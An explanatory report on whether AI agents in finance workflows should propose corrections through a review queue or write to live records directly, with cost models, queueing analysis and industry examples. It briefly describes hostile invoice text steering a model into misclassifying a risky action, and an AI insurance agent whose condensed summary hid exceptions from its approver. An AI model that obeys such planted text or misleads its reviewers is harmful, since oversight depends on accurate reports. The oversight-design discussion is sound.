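# Recommendation queues and direct write access for AI agents in operational workflows

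## The two designs and the steps between them

When an AI agent finds an error in a business's records of what it owes and to whom, it can correct the error itself or propose a correction and wait for a person to apply it. The first design is direct write access and the second is a recommendation queue. Accounting software now offers both, sometimes in the same product.

An AI agent is software that takes actions as well as producing text. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as a compound software system, containing one or more AI models, that operates and acts in an environment. For an agent in a finance department, the environment is the accounting system. Read access lets the agent look at a record in that system, and write access lets it change one. The live record is the version that the company's reports and payments draw on, not a copy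 or draft.

### One invoice, two paths

Suppose a plumber bills a company $640 for fixing a leak in its warehouse, and a clerk enters the invoice under the cost code for office equipment. A cost code is the number that assigns an expense to a budget. The company still pays the plumber the right amount, but until someone moves the charge, its records show $640 too much spending on office equipment and $640 too little on building repairs.

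The agent's first steps are the same under either design. It reads the invoice, the plumber's earlier invoices and the list of cost codes, and finds that all the earlier invoices went to building repairs. It then prepares a correction, a change to an existing business record meant to fix an error. Here it consists of the invoice number, the old code, the new code and a line giving the reason. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how agents work, describes a general cycle in which the agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant stored information, proposes an action, puts the proposal through a check, and executes it. For the plumber's invoice, the check might confirm that the new code exists and that the accounts for that month are still open.

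The two designs differ at the last step. Direct write access lets the agent change the live record without a person approving the change first, and possibly without anyone ever looking at it. The agent replaces the code, the system logs the change under the agent's account, and a budget report run a minute later shows the $640 under building repairs.

A recommendation queue is a list of proposed corrections that take effect only when a person approves them. The agent adds its correction to the queue, and the invoice stays under office equipment in the meantime. A reviewer, who can approve, edit or reject proposals, later reads the agent's reason, may also open the invoice, and decides. If the reviewer approves, the system writes the new code to the live record. A well-designed system first checks that nobody has changed the invoice since the agent filed the proposal, because an item can wait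 in the queue for days.

If the plumber had sold the office a water cooler instead, the earlier invoices would have led the agent to the same correction, which would have been wrong. A reviewer who opened the invoice could see the error and reject the proposal. With direct write access, the agent would replace the correct code with a wrong one.

### What changes with the design

The most visible difference is how soon a correction takes effect. With a queue, the original error stays in place while the proposal waits, and any report run in the meantime includes the error. With direct write access, corrections take effect without that wait, whether they are right or wrong.

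Moving from a queue to direct writes also shifts people's work from before a correction is made to afterwards. With a queue, someone has to look at every proposal, including the many that are plainly right. With direct writes, people spend time only on the corrections that somebody later checks or complains about, though each of those can take longer because someone has to find the bad change, work out which reports relied on it, and restore the record to its earlier state.

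An agent that feeds a queue needs read access to the live records and write access only to the queue. An agent that corrects records directly needs write access to them. Xu places read-only queries at the low-risk end of agent actions, and writes, deployments and payments at the high-risk, irreversible end. That grouping is coarse for comparing these two designs, because a company can restore a cost code far more easily than it can recover a payment.

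A queue can rest on permissions or only on instructions, and the two look alike to the reviewer. With permissions, the agent's account cannot change an invoice, so the agent can only propose changes. If the queue rests on instructions, the account can change invoices, but the agent is told to ask first. This works only if the agent recognises when it must ask, and Feng and colleagues list reliable recognition of consequential actions among the open questions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers to sort actions by risk using fixed rules rather than a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the request. Otherwise, hostile text in a document could lead the model to label a risky action as safe. This warning applies to supplier invoices because they come from outside the company.

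Responsibility is harder to establish. With a queue, the log can record who approved the change. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the time of the notification and of the response, and the decision. With direct writes, the log identifies only the agent's account, and the people who gave that account its permissions and set its rules are answerable for the change. The same guidance describes a standing approval, in which a reviewer approves one pattern of operation and later operations that match it go ahead unreviewed. AWS recommends that each standing approval be narrow, auditable and revocable, which is sensible advice for direct write access of any kind. It also warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", in which case the log identifies who was responsible but gives little evidence of whether that person examined the change. AWS offers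 this as engineering guidance, without measurements.

### The arrangements in between

Few systems are purely one design or the other. The arrangements below differ most in what happens when no one acts, which is common in a busy office.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | What a person does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Prepares the change outside the live record | Checks the draft and finalises it | The record stays as it was |
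| Approval before each action | Stops with the action ready, and carries it out once a person agrees | Approves, edits or rejects | The record stays as it was |
| Action unless a person objects in time | Announces the change, waits for a set period, then makes it | Objects, or lets it pass | The change goes through |
| Action with exceptions sent to people | Makes some changes and queues the rest | Reviews the queued ones | Some changes go through and the rest wait |
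| Action with later sampling | Makes every change | Checks a random selection afterwards | Every change stands |

An agent that only writes drafts and one that needs approval before each action both use a form of recommendation queue. An agent that acts unless a person objects has direct write access, because it can act without anyone having approved the action.

Microsoft's Payables Agent, part of its Business Central accounting software, drafts new invoices rather than correcting old ones, but the process is close to the plumber's case. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, the agent watches a mailbox, extracts the details from each PDF invoice, identifies the supplier and fills in a draft. Beside the fields that need review, it adds a note explaining why it chose the value. A supervisor can change the draft before finalising it, which turns it into a purchase invoice.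 If the agent has to create a new supplier record, that record is blocked at first, and no invoice for the supplier can proceed until a person lifts the block. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* adds that the agent has its own user identity, with permissions that an administrator assigns, and never posts an invoice without explicit human approval. The overview also marks certain steps that Microsoft intends to make optional in time, so a change of settings could move a company further down the table even though the same agent is doing the same work.

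Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from a company that sells network and developer services, illustrates approval before each action with sample code for expense claims. The program validates the claim, reports that it is waiting, and pauses for up to seven days. If the time runs out, it escalates or rejects the claim. Another sample sends a reminder after four hours and passes the matter to a manager after 24. AWS names blocking the operation as the typical fallback when approval doesn't arrive. Blocking is a safe default for an expense claim because no money leaves without approval, but it is less obviously safe for a correction because the error remains.

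Letting the agent act unless a person objects reverses that default. The error disappears even if every reviewer is away, but the protection of review is lost too, because the software cannot distinguish a reviewer who looked and agreed from one who never opened the notice.

Xero, an accounting-software company, leaves the exceptions to people in bank reconciliation, the task of matching bank transactions to a company's own records. Its agent, JAX, reconciles a transaction without review only when the estimated chance that the match is right is above a high cut-off, called a confidence threshold. Otherwise it suggests a match and leaves the line for a person. The trade publication CFOtech UK reports that Xero's internal goal is for JAX to reconcile more than 80% of bank statement lines. It also reports that users can edit or undo JAX's work and switch the automation on or off for each bank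 account. Xero's *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026), published in August, reports more than 100 million automatic reconciliations while the feature was still in beta, but that figure does not measure accuracy. Workday, which sells finance and personnel software, splits the same task into two steps. Its *Reconcile AI Matches Individually* describes an automatic run, after which a person reviews and accepts AI matches for the remaining lines.

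AWS divides actions by kind instead of by confidence. In its baseline, reads need no review, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and external messages need stricter approval. The plumber's correction would therefore wait for a reviewer however sure the agent was, unless a standing approval covered it. Xero's approach would apply a sufficiently confident match without review. AWS's guidance and Xero's widely used product thus differ on routine bookkeeping, but neither is obviously a mistake. The guidance covers agents of every sort, including ones that handle hostile input and can do lasting harm, while Xero has one narrow task and an undo function.

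People can check an agent's changes afterwards in more than one way. QuickBooks, Intuit's accounting software, posts some transactions without asking and, according to Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features*, marks them with a RULE or AUTO badge so that users can find them later. Users still choose which transactions to check, and people who browse tend to open the entries that already seem odd. An audit sample is a random selection of applied corrections that people check afterwards, so they can use it to estimate how many of all the corrections were wrong.

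### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up such a ladder long before language models existed. Their *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* is about how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance while a computer does part of the work. At the bottom of their ten-level scale a person does everything, and at the top a computer acts without consulting anyone. One of the middle levels is the veto arrangement, in which the computer gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's autonomy levels for agents back to this scale.

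A single scale combines jobs that a designer can automate separately. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed each its own level of automation. Both designs automate the gathering and analysis for the plumber's invoice to the same degree. They differ in how far they automate the action, and partly in how far they automate the choice, since a reviewer can pick another code. A queue gives reviewers a chance to stop wrong proposals but does not by itself make the agent's proposals more accurate, so its value depends on how well reviewers use that chance. Parasuraman and colleagues also caution that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to look for coding errors now judges whether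 the errors a machine flags are real, and skill at finding errors may not carry over to judging them.

Feng and colleagues rebuilt the scale around the user's role, with five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Despite the name, their level 4 approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle or reaches a consequential action, so the role fits the exceptions arrangement. A reviewer who approves every correction is closer to level 1, where an agent may suggest actions but does not execute them until the user agrees. Their observer can read logs and use an emergency switch, which is less control than a team has if it samples corrections and reverts the bad ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, also lists a scale on which the AI is the consultant at level 2 and the collaborator at level 3, whereas Feng and colleagues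 give those names to the user, in the opposite order. A buyer therefore learns very little about who approves what from a supplier's "level 3" label.

Their argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, is more useful for choosing between the two designs. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weaker one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. A better model makes fewer errors, which affects the choice, but somebody still has to decide what the agent may write.

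### The questions a designer must answer

In a hypothetical example, an accounts-payable team checks and pays a company's supplier invoices, and its agent finds 1,000 coding errors like the plumber's each day. The team must decide which corrections the agent may write directly and which a reviewer should see first.

1. What is a right correction worth, what does a wrong one cost, and what does it cost to have a person review either?
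2. How many proposals can the available people review in a day?
3. How often do reviewers stop a proposal that is wrong?
4. When staff can override an automatic decision, do their changes improve on it?
5. In what ways do direct writes go wrong, and what limits the damage?
6. What happened in back offices that used each design?
7. Where do the law or the company's own controls require a person, for instance under a rule that whoever proposes a change may not also approve it?
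8. Which corrections may the agent write, then, and how confident must it be in each?

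## What each design is worth per correction

The accounts-payable team can compare the two designs by putting a dollar value on one proposed correction under each. Leaving the invoice unchanged counts as zero. We assume for now that a reviewer can look at every proposal as soon as the agent files it, although real teams run short of reviewers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
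| p | Chance that the agent's correction is right | 0.95 |
| b | Benefit of a right correction | $8 |
| c | Cost of a wrong correction once it is in the live record | $60 |
| r | Cost of one review | $2 |
| a | Share of right proposals that reviewers approve | 0.97 |
| d | Catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers stop | 0.6 |

The list excludes the agent's running cost because it is the same under either design. That cost still affects whether the team should use an agent at all.

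### The two values

With direct write access, every correction reaches the live record. A share p of them earn the benefit b, and the rest incur the cost c:

Direct writing = p·b − (1 − p)·c = $7.60 − $3.00 = $4.60

With a queue, reviewers turn down a few right proposals, so the expected benefit shrinks to p·a·b. They also miss some wrong ones, which still do their damage. The team pays for a review every time, whatever the reviewer decides:

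Queue = p·a·b − (1 − p)·(1 − d)·c − r = $7.37 − $1.20 − $2.00 = $4.17

At 1,000 corrections a day, direct writing is worth $4,600 a day and the queue about $4,170. The queue stops 30 of the 50 wrong corrections, which avoids $1,800 of harm. But the reviews cost $2,000, and reviewers also turn down 28 or 29 right corrections worth $228.

This calculation treats a stopped proposal as worth nothing, but sometimes the reviewer will find the right code and enter it instead. If that happened every time and took no extra effort, it could add at most 24 cents per proposal, which would bring the queue to only $4.41. It does take effort, and the cost formula in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes the worker's effort to redo the task whenever a check finds an error.

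Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* developed the idea of using expected value to decide whether software should act or ask in 1999, around LookOut, an assistant for scheduling meetings. Lecture slides by Mutlu quote his principle that the best action under uncertainty depends on balancing expected benefits and drawbacks.

### When review pays

The queue is the better design when its value exceeds that of direct writing. Subtracting one formula from the other and collecting terms gives the condition:

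(1 − p)·d·c > r + p·(1 − a)·b

The left side is the harm that reviewers prevent. The right side is the cost of their working time and of the good corrections they turn down. In the example, the left side is $1.80 and the right side is about $2.23, so review loses 43 cents on each proposal. Each review stops 0.03 wrong corrections on average, so review saves money only if a wrong correction costs more than about $74 ($2.23 / 0.03).

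*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this kind of figure a break-even defect cost and recommends reporting it in place of an assumed price for errors. In its example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. The invoice team therefore only needs to know whether c is above or below $74.

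Once a wrong correction costs more than $152, direct writing is worse than leaving the errors alone. The queue remains worthwhile up to about $269. Above that, the wrong proposals that reviewers miss do more damage than all the right ones are worth, and the team should use neither design until the agent or the reviewers improve.

With c at $60, review would be worth its cost if reviewers caught more than about 74% of wrong proposals, if a review cost less than about $1.57, or if the agent were right less than about 94% of the time. If reviewers made no mistakes, review would be worth its cost once a wrong correction cost more than $40, so reviewers' errors account for the whole gap between $40 and $74.

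Some published calculations leave out reviewers' errors. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) studies software that either sends a support ticket to a department or leaves it for a person. It assigns a cost of zero to a correct automatic routing, one to a person's work and five to a wrong routing. Automatic routing is then worthwhile when it is at least 80% likely to be right. The same reasoning would let the invoice agent write a correction that is at least 96.7% likely to be right. When the example's reviewer errors are included, the threshold falls to 93.8%. Weaker review is therefore a reason to let the agent write more corrections by itself, at least while the alternative is the same weak review.

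### Paying for a better check

The condition treats the cost of a review and the catch rate as separate numbers, but a reviewer who spends longer on a proposal should catch more errors. Lijo uses a formula from search theory in which each additional minute of review reduces the chance of missing an error by the same proportion. If that holds for invoices, doubling the review to $4 would raise the catch rate from 60% to 84%, because the extra time would catch 60% of the remaining errors. The additional $2 would stop only 12 more wrong corrections per 1,000, so it pays only when a wrong correction costs more than about $167. A $1 review would catch about 37% of errors and break even when a wrong correction costs $67, slightly below the break-even point for the $2 review.

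In Lijo's model, making proposals easier to check is a better investment than making the AI more accurate. For the plumber's invoice, that might mean showing the earlier invoices beside the proposed code. Easier checking reduces both uncaught errors and total cost, whereas a more accurate AI mainly saves checking time until it is accurate enough to need no checking. These predictions assume that people choose their checking time sensibly.

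People may also check less as the agent improves. Suppose the agent's accuracy rises from 95% to 96% and reviewers relax, so that their catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. The queue's value drops from $4.17 to $4.01, while the value of direct writing rises to $5.28. Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer that checks figures in drafts against company filings. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

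*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. A person working with an AI either accepts its answer quickly or takes the time to solve the problem themselves. Extra accuracy adds little on problems the person would solve anyway, so the pair can get less value from the most accurate AI than from a less accurate one.

### Measuring the six quantities

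A team can estimate p by having someone code a random sample of the agent's proposals from the original invoices, without seeing the agent's answers. The sample has to be large. If 10 of 200 proposals are wrong, the true error rate is plausibly between about 3% and 9%. The break-even cost is $124 at 3% and $41 at 9%, so the sample can't settle the choice when c is $60. If 100 of 2,000 are wrong, the break-even cost is between roughly $61 and $90, which just about settles the choice if the other figures are right.

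One accuracy figure for all corrections can mislead. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. Every model extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, but average accuracy on reconciliation was about 80%. Most of that shortfall came from one model, which scored 32% on reconciliation and 93% across all the work. An agent that reads a supplier's name correctly may still be poor at deciding which budget the bill belongs to, so the team should measure those jobs separately. Ahuja also found that two models had been marked wrong for a correct answer because of an error in his own answer key, so the team should recheck an auditor's answer when it disagrees with the agent's.

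The agent's stated confidence can't replace this work. In Gupta's tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, reported 100% confidence on every ticket when its instructions included examples, but it was right on only 46%. He could correct the average by comparing past confidence with past results, but he couldn't use a score that never varied to tell good answers from bad ones.

The benefit b is what the original error would have cost if left uncorrected, such as the time spent finding it at month end or the cost of a budget decision based on wrong figures. Teams can usually only estimate b. It matters much less for choosing between the designs than for deciding whether to use the agent, because either design provides most of the benefit. Doubling b to $16 raises the break-even cost only from $74 to about $82.

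Estimating the cost c deserves far more effort. A team can trace a sample of wrong corrections and add up the hours spent finding them, restoring the records and reissuing reports, but this total leaves out errors that nobody noticed. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) suggests defining the price of an error as the amount the organisation would pay to avoid it. A finance manager who can't put a figure on a wrong cost code can probably say whether she would pay $74 to prevent it.

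To estimate r, the team should time complete reviews, including opening the invoice and dealing with rejected proposals, and multiply the average time, hard cases included, by the reviewer's hourly cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of verifying AI work even as AI becomes cheaper, so a falling software bill doesn't show that r is falling too.

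The queue's log is not enough to estimate a and d. In the example, reviewers reject 58 or 59 of every 1,000 proposals. Nearly half of those are correct proposals rejected by mistake, but the log would look the same if every rejection were justified. Someone has to recheck a sample of approved and rejected proposals, or add known errors to the queue and count how many of those errors reviewers reject.

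Of the six, c and d are the most likely to be guesses. Gupta says he assumed his cost ratio, and he reran his analysis with 16 combinations of costs. In 14 of them, choosing which tickets to automate beat automating all or none. An invoice team that has to guess should also try several combinations to see whether its decision changes.

### Evidence on what review costs

Human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of a customer-service agent in banking, according to a McKinsey finding cited in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a November 2026 opinion article in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB. Tokens, the units of text by which AI suppliers charge, accounted for 20 to 25%.

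The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for managers that quotes AI prices from early July 2026. McKinsey attributes its observations to experience with clients. The article's text names no banks, gives no sample size and doesn't explain how anyone measured the costs, so the figure is best read as a consultancy's estimate for one kind of work. It also excludes fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total cost.

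A high review share doesn't mean there is too much oversight, because the share doesn't account for the damage a wrong correction does. If tokens cost 70 cents per correction in the invoice example, review would make up 74% of the variable cost whether a wrong correction did $10 of damage or $1,000. The share also depends on token prices and use. CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports a later McKinsey warning that banks' spending on tokens could reach 20% of their total labour costs, so the share may already be changing.

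The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* repeats the 70 to 75% oversight figure and adds that 60% of an agentic task's cost goes on refining answers. McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?* gives the 60% figure while explaining why companies' AI bills keep rising as token prices fall. The 60% is not another measure of reviewers' wages, so adding it to the oversight share would make no sense.

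An organisation's review costs also depend on how many cases it reviews. In its guide, McKinsey expects experts to look at 10 to 20% of an agent's runs in bank customer onboarding. In Ahuja's tests, when the tools cited their sources and stated a confidence for each answer, a person still had to check 49% of the output to aim for a remaining error rate of 1%, and 3 of 20 configurations missed that target. Without stated confidence, the person had to check everything. Ahuja's study is small, and his documents were mostly synthetic and cleaner than real ones, but he describes how he got the 49% figure.

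Review can also take a long time relative to the work itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, considers an expert who tries the model, reviews the result and does the job personally if it isn't good enough. From its data, Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times even if every output were right, which means checking took over a quarter of the time needed to do the job unaided. Those tasks averaged seven hours of expert work, and checking a cost code is much simpler. The ratio is still worth measuring, because a reviewer who has to recode the invoice to check the proposal does the same work the clerk used to do.

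### What the averages leave out

Delay reduces the value of the queue. If a wrong correction cost $90 instead of $60, immediate review would be worth 47 cents more per proposal than direct writing. But if waiting for review reduced the benefit of each right correction by 60 cents, direct writing would be worth more even at that higher cost. The loss would probably vary over the month, because a correction that misses the monthly close may arrive after managers have used the report.

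Rare large losses are easy to miss when estimating c. Suppose one in 1,000 wrong corrections costs $40,020 and the rest cost $20 each. The average is $60, as in the example, but a team that traced 200 wrong corrections would have about an 82% chance of finding no expensive ones and estimating c at $20. If the rare loss were $60,020, the average would be $80 and review would be worth its cost, but the team would probably still estimate $20. A company also can't tell from an average whether it could absorb the rare loss.

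Some of the harm falls on outsiders. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* prices an error at what the organisation using the system would pay to avoid it. A supplier whose payment is delayed by a wrong record bears a cost that the organisation may never see. Such losses are included in c only if the team decides to add an estimate of them.

A wrong correction can also lead to later errors, because the agent may use it as evidence, just as it coded the plumber's invoice by looking at earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a cost formula in which the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Because of that growth, the cheapest policy can be to review only some actions, whereas it would otherwise be to review all or none. In the example, preventable harm is $1.80 per correction and review costs $2.23, so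 direct writing is cheaper when each correction is taken alone. But if the harm per correction would be 50% higher when nobody reviewed anything, the cheapest policy under the formula is to write only about 24% of corrections directly. A single fault that causes many wrong corrections is a separate danger, which an average does not represent well.

The team can also use reviewers' decisions to learn which suppliers confuse the agent and improve its instructions. Running the queue instead of direct writes costs the example team about $428 a day, or $8,560 over 20 working days. If better instructions raised the agent's accuracy from 95% to 96%, direct writing would be worth $680 a day more, and the team would recover the $8,560 in 13 working days. The team would first have to recheck the rejected corrections, because nearly half of them were right and the agent would otherwise learn to avoid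 similar ones.

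## How many proposals people can review

In the dollar comparison, a reviewer could look at every proposal as soon as the agent filed it. Suppose instead that the invoice team has three reviewers, who each spend three minutes on a proposal. At $40 an hour, that is the same $2 per review used above. Each reviewer gets through 20 proposals an hour, so in a seven-hour day the three of them clear 420 of the agent's 1,000 proposals.

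A reviewed proposal is still worth $4.17 on average. If reviewers pick their 420 proposals a day at random, the queue earns about $1,750 a day, or 38% of the $4,600 that direct writing earns. An agent that found 2,000 errors a day would not make the queue more valuable, because reviewers would still review only 420 proposals.

### How the backlog grows

Reviewers fall 580 proposals further behind each working day, so the backlog reaches 11,600 after 20 working days. If they review the oldest first, a proposal filed then waits about 28 working days for review.

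The 38% figure is based on the assumption that late corrections are worth as much as early ones. If the wait halved the benefit of a right correction, the queue would earn only about $200 a day.

Having few reviewers also strengthens the case for letting the agent write directly. With only three reviewers, most of the right corrections never take effect, so the break-even cost of a wrong correction rises from about $74 to about $128, even if delay costs nothing. Above $128, leaving 580 errors a day in the records does less harm than letting the agent write all 1,000 corrections unchecked.

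### Why waits grow below full capacity

Proposals will still have to wait if a team hires just enough reviewers to handle the average number that arrive. Proposals arrive unevenly, and a reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock can't save that time for a rush at eleven.

For a single reviewer, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of reviews the reviewer can finish in an hour, λ is the number of proposals that arrive in an hour, and W is the average time in hours from arrival to decision, including the review. If the reviewer can finish 20 reviews an hour, the average time is six minutes with 10 arrivals an hour, 30 minutes with 18, and five hours with 19.8. Going from 18 to 19.8 arrivals is only a 10% increase, but it makes the average time ten times as long because the spare capacity for clearing a rush falls from two reviews an hour to one every five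 hours.

The formula assumes that proposals arrive independently at random and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly three minutes, the wait for a review to start would halve. If an agent instead files all its work overnight, even eight reviewers would need more than six hours to reach the last of 1,000 proposals. The five-hour figure is also a long-run average, and a queue so close to capacity can take months to settle there, so short waits in the first two weeks are weak evidence that waits will stay short.

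Sharing one list among reviewers speeds up decisions and takes almost no extra effort. If three reviewers each have a separate list that receives 18 proposals an hour, the average time to a decision is 30 minutes. If they share one list that receives 54 an hour, the average is about 11 minutes, because no reviewer sits idle while proposals are waiting.

### Bottlenecks measured outside the back office

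Some of the clearest measurements come from software development, where AI has made writing code much faster but people often still check it. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes are added to the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

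Automated AI reviewers did most of the additional checking. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while human approvals without a comment stayed at about half.

The time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell because more of the company's work bypassed careful human review. For pull requests that a human reviewed with comments, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

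The share of pull requests that were merged stayed about level, as did the share that undid earlier ones, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss many defects. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on spending for AI tools, and developers chose when to start using AI. The figures on reviewers describe what happened at this company but don't show that AI caused it.

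*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding more reviewing agents can't eliminate the risk of error when they all rely on the same incomplete material. For example, if an agent files a plumber's invoice for a water cooler under building repairs because it has read only his earlier invoices, a second agent that has read only those invoices would make the same mistake.

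*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same gap between producing work and finishing it in a much larger group of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. After developers adopted three generations of AI tools, their commits, or saved sets of code changes, rose by 180%, but their published releases rose by only 30%. The 180% includes work by agents that run on their own, whose effect on releases the study didn't estimate. Without that work, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

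Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that people still perform, such as review. In their model, human effort and AI output are poor substitutes for each other, so even unlimited automation of the first stage produces a limited gain in finished work. The three invoice reviewers are an extreme case, since extra proposals produce no gain. But Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from how the gains shrank at each stage, and did not measure a queue of waiting work.

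Wikipedia provides evidence from the opposite case, in which a machine with direct write access stopped working. ClueBot NG reverts suspected vandalism on the English-language site without prior approval. It went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that the time taken to revert edits almost doubled during the outages. Others eventually reverted the edits that were missed at first, but far more slowly.

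The slower repairs during the bot's outages are good evidence that direct writes save time, but they don't show how well a recommendation queue would work. Nobody received proposals from the bot during the outages, so people had to find the vandalism as well as remove it. A delay also matters more on a public page than in a cost code that nobody will read until month end.

### What the remedies cost

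The invoice team can make better use of its reviewers or hire more. The table shows the effect of each remedy separately, using invented but plausible figures. The daily values are net of reviewers' wages and based on the assumptions that reviewers still catch 60% of wrong proposals and that delay costs nothing.

| Remedy | Assumption | Reviewed per day | Value per day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
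| None | Three reviewers, random order | 420 | $1,750 | 580 errors a day remain |
| Sort by value | 200 right corrections would be worth $24 each and 800 worth $4 | 420 | $3,890 | Low-value proposals may never get a review |
| Group like cases | Half the proposals come in groups of ten, and a group takes six minutes | 820 | $4,220 | One mistaken approval can affect ten records |
| Set expiry dates | Proposals lapse after five working days | 420 | $1,750 | The errors remain when proposals lapse |
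| Show better evidence | A review takes two minutes | 630 | $3,050 | Software work, and reliance on what the screen shows |
| Add reviewers | Eight people instead of three | 1,000 | $3,930 | $1,400 a day in extra wages |

If some corrections matter much more than others, sorting proposals by value is the easiest way to get a large improvement. The team needs only a rough estimate of value, based on something like the size of the invoice or whether its month is about to close. Once reviewers have dealt with the 200 valuable proposals, reviewing each of the rest is worth only about 49 cents, so the team could reasonably give the reviewers other work. Sorting wouldn't help if all corrections were worth about the same.

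Grouping works well when the agent proposes the same change for many invoices from one supplier. The reviewer checks the reasoning once and scans the list for exceptions, but could miss one, such as an invoice for a water cooler. If the catch rate on grouped proposals fell from 60% to 20%, the team would lose $600 of the daily value in the table but would still be much better off than if it reviewed 420 proposals one by one.

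An expiry date limits the backlog but doesn't help reviewers get through more proposals. It can even waste effort if they take the oldest first, because every proposal they open will be almost five days old. Taking the newest first gives 420 proposals a prompt decision and lets the rest expire. The agent should keep a record of expired proposals, or it will find the same errors and propose the same fixes again.

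People can review more proposals, with less effort on each, when the evidence is better. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes how her team at Google attaches an AI-written guide to each pull request. The guide summarizes the changes and explains what they might break and how risky they are. She doesn't report how much time this saves. However, reviewers may judge the summary instead of the record. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI insurance agent that condenses three separate exceptions into "one material issue", which a junior underwriter then approves. For invoices, the screen should show the original bill beside the agent's explanation.

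Adding reviewers is the simplest remedy, but a full-time reviewer can add more capacity than the team needs. Seven reviewers could clear 980 proposals a day, but the backlog would still grow by 20 a day. An eighth would clear only those 20, which would be worth about $123, less than the reviewer's $280 wage. The team would do better to borrow someone for part of the day.

Each remedy alone leaves the queue earning less than direct writing's $4,600, but combining two of them can raise it above that amount. Five reviewers who needed two minutes per proposal could review all 1,000, and the queue would earn about $4,770, provided that faster reviews caught as many errors.

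### How approvals go stale

A record can change while a proposal to update it waits for review. If 1% of invoices change on any working day for unrelated reasons, about a quarter will have changed by the end of a 28-day wait, and the agent's proposals for them may no longer be right. Boonstra describes the same problem in code. A teammate renames a function in a shared file, and an agent working from the previous day's copy writes code that calls it by its old name.

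An approval can also become outdated before the system applies it. Suppose that at noon a reviewer approves moving the plumber's $640 charge to building repairs, but the system writes approved corrections overnight. In the afternoon, a colleague learns that the landlord will refund the repair and moves the charge to a different code. If the overnight run relies on the noon approval, it replaces the colleague's correct code with the wrong one, and the log shows that a person approved the change.

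Bhadane and colleagues propose storing each approval with the facts and rules it depended on. If any of them changes, the approval no longer permits the action, even if the old value later returns. The system checks again immediately before it acts, and no relevant change can occur between that check and the action. In an accounting system, a version number can provide much of this protection. The system writes the new code only if the invoice still has the version number that the reviewer saw, and otherwise sends the proposal back.

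They tested the idea by replaying 42 scripted cases, including 15 in which a change after approval made the approval invalid. Their system identified all 15, stopping 14 actions beforehand and compensating for one that had already taken effect. They compared it with a system designed never to recheck an approval, which identified none. The researchers wrote the cases and rules themselves and used no live agent. The replay therefore shows that their system follows its specification. It doesn't show how often approvals become invalid at work or whether the system beats a simpler check made just before the write. Two of the four authors use an email domain named after runtime control, which suggests a commercial interest.

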